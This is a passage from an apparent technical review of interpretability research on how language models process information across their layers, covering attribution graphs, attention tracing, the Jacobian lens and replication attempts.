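Zhang and colleagues then removed layers while models solved GSM8K problems, and found that removing middle layers disturbed later layers most. They also scored attention heads by whether pairs of them seemed to combine information or just preserve it. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads that combined information, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the heads that preserved it. The scores are crude because they use only how the sizes of the heads' outputs vary over time, and the main analysis used ten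 questions. Still, the results usefully qualify the deletion experiments on ordinary text, because a middle layer that is dispensable for most next words can still matter for a maths problem.

Whether the middle layers compress anything depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues estimated that activations at the last position occupy fewer dimensions there. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B name objects from descriptions, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They found that the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among the vectors for different objects rose sharply between about 45% and 50% of the model's depth.

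These findings may be compatible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how the tokens of one text differ, where the first token dominates. Xu and colleagues measured how the last token differs across many questions, and Zhang and colleagues estimated how many directions are available close to a given activation. A model could plausibly score low on one measure and high on another at the same layer.

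Xu and colleagues also found that the main directions change quickly from layer to layer in the first half, then stay largely the same to the end. When they patched or removed the part of the activation that persists, the model's predictions changed accordingly. This supports a transition near the middle. A second boundary between the middle and late layers is less clear, since the later layers continue to use much the same directions.

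Shao and colleagues do propose such a boundary. They compared activations for the same reasoning question in different languages and found that similarity rises, stays high through the middle layers, and falls near the output. For different questions in the same language, similarity falls and then rises. They therefore divide the model into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization layers, much like the input, concept and output spaces that Wendler and colleagues proposed. The pattern held in two models, five languages and four datasets. It shows where a question's content affects the activations more than its language does, but calling the middle layers "reasoning" is an interpretation, because activations can be similar without the model having inferred anything.

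Shao and colleagues also label some of the later reasoning layers "idle" because the activations before and after each one have a cosine similarity above 0.95. This is a weak basis for the label, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ by 32% of their length, enough to change the top token. They expect harder tasks to leave fewer layers idle, but Csordás and colleagues found that problem difficulty did not affect how much depth their models used.

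*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, December 2026) questions whether all the tokens in a text go through the stages together. The researchers switched off attention in Pythia 410M from a chosen layer onwards, at every position except the last, and checked how this changed the next-token prediction at individual words. Starting at a later layer generally had a smaller effect, as the stage accounts would predict. But the effect shrank differently for "recognition" and "symbolic", two neighbouring words in the same prompt, and not always steadily.

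Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that computation across depth is "both more heterogeneous and more asynchronous" than averages over layers suggest. Their evidence is thin on its own, because they present only two prompts on one small model and set no threshold for when a prediction counts as settled. They also warn that an output surviving without attention in late layers doesn't prove that this attention is unnecessary. But Gupta and colleagues had already found that predictions of punctuation and common words settle several layers before predictions of nouns and verbs. So at a single layer, a model may be refining its prediction after one word while still gathering context for the next.

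## 2025: tracing a computation from input to output with attribution graphs

Deleting or swapping layers can show how much a model depends on each one, but not what the layers pass to one another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to follow a computation through the layers, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features are active on a prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer.

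### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder can identify the features at one layer, but it doesn't show how the next MLP uses them. The MLP passes them through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders, which use a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input and so can replace the MLP.

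Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream entering the MLP of layer $\ell$ and $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted output of that MLP,

$$f_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{j \to \ell} f_j$$

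JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

Features that span layers make the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same feature in several consecutive layers. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version produced them only in layer 1.

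The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs at once with their best transcoder. The model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions.

### From features to a graph

A 50% match is too low for studying a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They then build and test the graph as follows:

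1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides each vector. Hold both fixed from here on.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features plus an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature $s$ on each later feature $t$, which is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the value of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the input of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
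4. Prune features and connections with little influence on the answer.
5. Label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones into "supernodes".
6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, everything between two features is linear, so a feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 3. A Texas feature with a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and a feature for naming capitals with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.8. The total of 3.8 activates the Austin feature, though neither contribution would be enough alone.

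For pruning, influence has to include indirect paths. The researchers take the absolute size of each connection, scale those entering each node so that they sum to one, and put the results in a matrix $P$. The entries of $P^2$ then cover paths of two steps, those of $P^3$ paths of three steps, and so on, so the total influence is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning typically removes about 90% of a graph's nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph can still include hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

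### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

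When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding California features. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Earlier two-hop studies had found that the intermediate answer becomes readable inside a model. Here, changing the intermediate answer changed the final answer to match, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer.

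Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Google's open model Gemma-2 2B using *circuit-tracer*, their free software for making these graphs. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, such large values show what the features can do but not how much the model normally relies on them.

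### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The rest of the line usually has to change for the new ending to make sense. After a first line about the silver moon, for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

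The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they activated features for making a comparison. The planned ending therefore helped determine the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder sometimes fails to capture the plan.

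Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with simpler cases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Removing the largest model's features for the planned word made it worse at this. Strengthening the corresponding features in the 4B and 8B models helped them on examples they had got wrong.

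With rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyming sound with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but there was little sign that they planned the second line around it. When the last word was removed and the steered model had to predict it again, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the line written for the new rhyme. Unlike the test on Haiku, this one changed sounds rather than whole words. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every model able to rhyme plans its lines as Haiku does.

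### Antonyms in three languages

Haiku can also give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found similar circuits for all three prompts, with language-specific features near the input and output and shared features between them. In the first few layers, features at the last position indicate the language, while early features at the word "small" represent size. In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active at the last position. These activate shared features for "large", and later features turn that concept into a word in the right language.

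The researchers changed each part separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Substituting features for "hot", also from English, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym experiment used six times the features' normal strength, although about four times was enough to change the answer in all three languages.

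Lindsey and colleagues classed 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. To test more broadly whether languages share features, they compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end, which is consistent with the small multilingual models that Harrasse and colleagues trained.

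English still had an advantage. The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. Producing the French or Chinese word relied more on language-specific features. This supports the view that English is the default output of a shared space.

### Connections between layers

A lens might show "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at another, but it can't show whether "Texas" contributed to "Austin". The graphs estimate that contribution directly. They also include connections that skip many layers, such as the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

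Most of the graphs start with features for particular tokens, have more abstract features in the middle and end with features that promote particular outputs. This broadly fits the stages that other researchers had proposed, but the steps of one computation don't necessarily occupy separate bands of layers. In a Gemma graph that Hanna and colleagues published, the Texas features at "Dallas" range from layer 4 to layer 20 of 26, and the features for naming a capital, at the last position, range from layer 7 to layer 21.

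In many of the graphs, nodes at the last position appear at every depth, while those at earlier positions are mostly in the earlier layers. This suggests that the model gathers information from previous tokens fairly early, then does much of the remaining computation at the last position. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping late layers at earlier tokens barely changed later predictions.

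However, a cross-layer transcoder can make a computation appear to happen earlier than it does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this on a small network that computes a logical function in known steps. The transcoder gave the right outputs but replaced a chain of steps with separate one-step calculations from the input.

The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature adds to different layers. Joining four vectors of length 1 into one long vector gives a combined length of only 2, so four separate features with one such vector each would incur roughly twice the penalty. The transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by using an early feature to predict what later layers will compute instead of representing the later steps. The tuned lens has a similar weakness, since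 it can also show an answer before the model has computed it.

### Prompts the method can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successful cases. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there, which sometimes hides the computation. For example, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, but the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms.

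The replacement model can also respond differently from the original when someone changes a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed considerably more after further layers. The graphs are therefore less reliable for long chains of steps than for steps between nearby layers.

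A lot of the work is manual. The transcoder often splits one idea among many features, so the researchers had to group them. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough for all their cases. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text, and still relied on human experts to extract the final circuit.

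Each graph also covers a single prompt. In a joint review on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several organisations compare the graphs to records of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The researchers also warn that transcoders can break up geometric structure. For example, others had found that models represent numbers along a helix, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

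Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared the method with an existing explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. Goodfire's graph also included features that promote later years, but the most influential one promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. For example, it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The transcoder's features were therefore relevant, but they did not clearly capture the comparison between the two years.

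### Explaining where attention goes

Frozen attention was the most serious gap, because the graphs used the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph showed that the name came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had explained this kind of copying in much smaller models in 2021, and the new method explained less of it than their work had.

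In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If sparse autoencoders split the activations at the current position and an earlier one into features with values $f_i$ and $g_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the main part of a head's attention score before softmax is

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big)$$

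Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention, and the rest of the score comes from biases and reconstruction errors. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. For this they used autoencoders at every layer, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially when a connection skips layers. But with autoencoders, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

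At the second "Aunt", the heads that copied "Sally" responded to a feature on that name that meant roughly "name of an aunt or uncle". Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the French antonym task, suppressing features for "opposite" in the queries made the model output synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

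The method also explained a multiple-choice answer that the original graphs could not. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The original graph showed only that it had copied the letter "B". The new analysis found features for a correct answer at option B, and these features attracted attention from the last position. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features at B and adding them to the other options.

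In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. They find that attention is high when query and key features align within these components.

Explaining one high score doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because softmax divides attention among all the earlier positions according to their relative scores. To explain why Haiku attended to "Sally", a researcher may also need to know what kept the scores of other words low. Kamath and colleagues' method calculates those scores too, but people still have to search them by hand for the features that matter.

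## 2026: the Jacobian lens and a proposed workspace in the middle layers

An attribution graph requires a large trained dictionary of features and explains only one prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs much less computation, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, but it is designed to find concepts that the model could put into words at any later point. They used it to argue that the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude models hold a small set of concepts that many parts of the model can use. They compare this to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the human brain has.

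### From derivatives to a list of tokens

If we change the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later one. For very small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, gives the proportions. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much coordinate $i$ of the final vector shifts per unit change in coordinate $j$ of the activation.

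Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over every position $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. They then applied the model's usual output step:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

This gives one fixed matrix per layer without any training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists.

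If we set $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. We can write the final vector at the same position as $h_L = h_\ell + F(h_\ell)$, where $F$ is everything the later layers add. The Jacobian is then $I + \partial F / \partial h_\ell$. The logit lens omits the second term, which describes how the later layers respond to the activation. It also omits the activation's effect on later positions, which passes only through attention.

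The toy model used earlier for the logit lens shows how the J-lens differs from both older lenses. In the version where layer 3 swaps the two coordinates of the stream, the layer's Jacobian is the same matrix that a tuned lens would have to learn, so the J-lens recovers "bank" without training. In the original version, suppose layer 3 adds the same vector, (−1, 5), for every text. The derivative of a constant is zero, so $J_2$ is the identity and the J-lens shows "water" at layer 2, whereas a tuned lens would show "bank" too early.

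In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, one of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment on the work, discusses why derivatives help. He argues that a tiny change is too small for later layers to compute anything new from it, so its effect reflects what is already there. He also thinks that measuring effects at later positions accounts for much of the improvement over the logit lens. After "Michael Jordan", for example, a model looks up "basketball" even though the word is unlikely to come next. In the published tests, versions of the J-lens that measured effects at a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

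The lens can show concepts unrelated to the text the model is writing. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. At a fragment of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. In the last few layers, it showed the next piece of "crookedly".

### The J-space and the coordinate swap

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation is some combination of J-lens vectors, and saying that an activation lies in their span tells us very little. They therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few of the vectors can produce:

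$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. In a two-dimensional stream with $k = 1$, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one per token. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, which an algorithm finds approximately. A sparse autoencoder does something similar, but here every direction already has a token as its label. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

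To test whether a model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. They put the J-lens vectors of the two tokens in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ allows for vectors that aren't at right angles. Suppose the vector for "spider" points along the first of three coordinates and the vector for "ant" along the second. The swap then turns (4, 1, 5) into (1, 4, 5), with the third coordinate unchanged.

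### Changing an unspoken step

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind. The answer matching the new concept ranked first in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap also changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light", and the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

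Swapping the intermediate concept (such as "spider") took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer (such as "8"), which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the vector for "spider" happened to contain a little of the vector for "8", and the swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. Without using the lens, they built a probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split each probe into a J-space part, which held only about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

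| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match (90 prompts) |
|---|---|
| The two tokens' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the old concept in place, and the old concept may have outweighed the new one. This could explain part of the drop to 6%, even if the remainder has some effect of its own.

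The results were similar when the model had to report what it was thinking of. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", but after a swap it said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors found without the lens and swapped only their J-space part. This put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector instead. The J-space part had the larger effect even though it held only 6% to 7% of the variance.

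In longer calculations, intermediate results appear in the J-lens in order. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. To check these depths without J-lens vectors, the researchers replaced one value of an intermediate result with another by adding the difference between their average activations, one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, and replacing 42 only at around 79%.

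On Sonnet 4.5, swapping "doubled" for "tripled" in the same problem changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model probably does the first addition outside the J-space.

If many parts of the model draw on the same vector, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may not match the J-lens vectors for number tokens.

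### Tasks that don't need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about as often in all three tasks, so a concept can appear in the lens without affecting what the model does.

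In another test, a concept entered the J-space mainly when the model was asked about it. A model has to track the length of a line to break it in the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text with short lines, the lens almost never showed a number. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

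To test this more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer. The table shows how Sonnet 4.5 did on most of the tasks.

| Almost unaffected by the heaviest ablation | Fell well below the normal score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
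|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Recalling trivia |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating and summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The model's performance on school maths problems was much less affected when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could read intermediate results from the text.

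Gurnee and colleagues see a division between automatic and flexible processing. But the model mostly chooses or copies an answer in the left column's tasks, while it has to produce one in the right column's, so some of the gap may reflect how exact the output has to be. They also say they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space, which makes the distinction hard to test.

### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

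Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100, so each number can be read as a percentage of depth. Several measures change at around layer 38 and again at around layer 92. The researchers call the layers before, between and after these two points the sensory, workspace and motor layers, by analogy with the brain.

| Measure | Sensory (0 to about 38) | Workspace (about 38 to 92) | Motor (about 92 to 100) |
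|---|---|---|---|
| How often the J-lens shows the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Rising steeply |
| Kurtosis of the token scores | Mostly near zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence of the top token across positions | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Few | Most of the stream | Slightly more |

Excess kurtosis measures how far a set of scores $s$ is dominated by a few extreme values:

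$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(s - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and would be about 95 if 1% of tokens scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Low kurtosis in the early layers means that the lens doesn't single out any particular tokens there. Persistence measures whether the same token stays at the top from one position to the next. A topic can last for a whole sentence, while a guess at the next word usually changes with every token.

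The layers also fall into three blocks when compared directly. For each layer, the researchers measured the similarity between every pair of J-lens vectors, then compared these similarities across layers. The patterns were alike within roughly the first third of the model, within a long middle stretch and within a short final one. Some other models changed more gradually from layer to layer, and sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

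All these measures depend on the J-lens, so they may show where the lens works rather than where the model changes. The early layers are farthest from the output, and one average matrix may poorly summarize everything that happens in between. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the first third of the model lacks concepts it could put into words or the lens misses them.

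They therefore ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. At every layer, they measured where the activation $h_\alpha$ fell between the activations for the two unmixed countries:

$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert^2}$$

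This share is 0 for country B and 1 for country A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, so the model had settled on one country. The results cover 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

The experiment is good evidence that something changes in the first half of the model, but the switch sharpened gradually, mostly between layers 21 and 42. The part of the activation outside the J-space also began to switch sharply, slightly later, so abrupt switching is not specific to the J-space. A stack of nonlinear layers might amplify small differences even in a model with no workspace.

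The later boundary has no comparable independent test. The researchers located it from the lens's statistics and don't offer a principled definition that separates workspace concepts from preparation for the next token. Some next-token predictions already appear in the middle layers' J-space.

The workspace layers also differ in what they do. In one test, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing the vector from layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely under both instructions. The earlier layers seem to use the concept to select an answer, and the later layers seem to use it to produce the word.

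### How much the J-space holds and where it goes

In the workspace layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but they represent fewer separate ideas because many belong to related words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at any position across all the workspace layers, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few, so the model was probably representing the category rather than remembering each word.

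Gurnee and colleagues then looked in the weights for signs that other parts of the model make special use of the J-space. They measured how large an output the next MLP produced for input directions of equal length. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while the directions that neurons write to showed no similar increase.

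The researchers also picked out the 1% of attention heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. Switching these off changed the model's top next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But when the researchers added a concept to the activations and asked the model to report it, switching off the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

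In their part of the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness point out a weakness. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too. The scores are also averages over many vectors, so the heads could be copying only fragments of the J-space. Ablating the heads is therefore more informative than measuring the weights.

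### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. This is a reasonable shortcut, since Anthropic's own lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and says he believes that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. The individual results were more mixed:

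- **Reports:** swapping the item the model was thinking of had a weak effect in the right direction.
- **Layers:** the three blocks were less distinct, with perhaps four or five overlapping bands.
- **Languages and typing errors:** these tests worked.
- **Two-hop questions:** swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one.
- **Rhymes and arithmetic:** these tests failed.

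A simpler explanation for the two-hop result is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may share a general "French" component, so replacing "France" also replaces part of the answer. Nanda thinks a shared component is an unlikely explanation for Claude's result, where swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier than swapping the answer. He thinks his own questions were so easy that they couldn't separate the two steps, and that mistakes in the setup or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The replication supports the method, but it is still unclear how closely other models match Claude.

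A replication on two much smaller models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, gave a negative result. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium.

This measure doesn't test the original work's main claim. On Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens agreed less with the model's next-token predictions than either older lens did through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a lens that shows the next token can hide the steps that lead to it. A fair test would need prompts with a known intermediate concept, and GPT-2 may be too small to compute such concepts reliably.

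The GPT-2 replication also checked tokens up to five places ahead, and the J-lens again did worse. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens takes later tokens into account. Still, the J-lens estimates what an activation tends to make the model write across many texts, whereas the test measured how well it predicted the next words in one particular text. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement.

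### Concepts without a token, and newer lenses

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token, so it shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Even when all the relevant words appear, the list doesn't show how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from one fact about spiders or from three unrelated thoughts.

To handle longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words $w$, Claude wrote passages that ended just before the word would naturally appear. From the average activation $\mu_w$ at the end of those passages, they computed

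$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Marks and Tegmark had used a similar correction when classifying true and false statements. With these vectors, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for the first pieces of the two names couldn't do. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, however, it sometimes showed the answer in early layers before the intermediate steps.

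The J-lens can also reveal different concepts when a model's vocabulary has different tokens. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group found them in the J-lens output after ambiguous text, including a line that could have been either prose or verse. When they steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns and rhymes less often. They call this preliminary, partly because it is hard to rule out that the steering simply disrupted the model.

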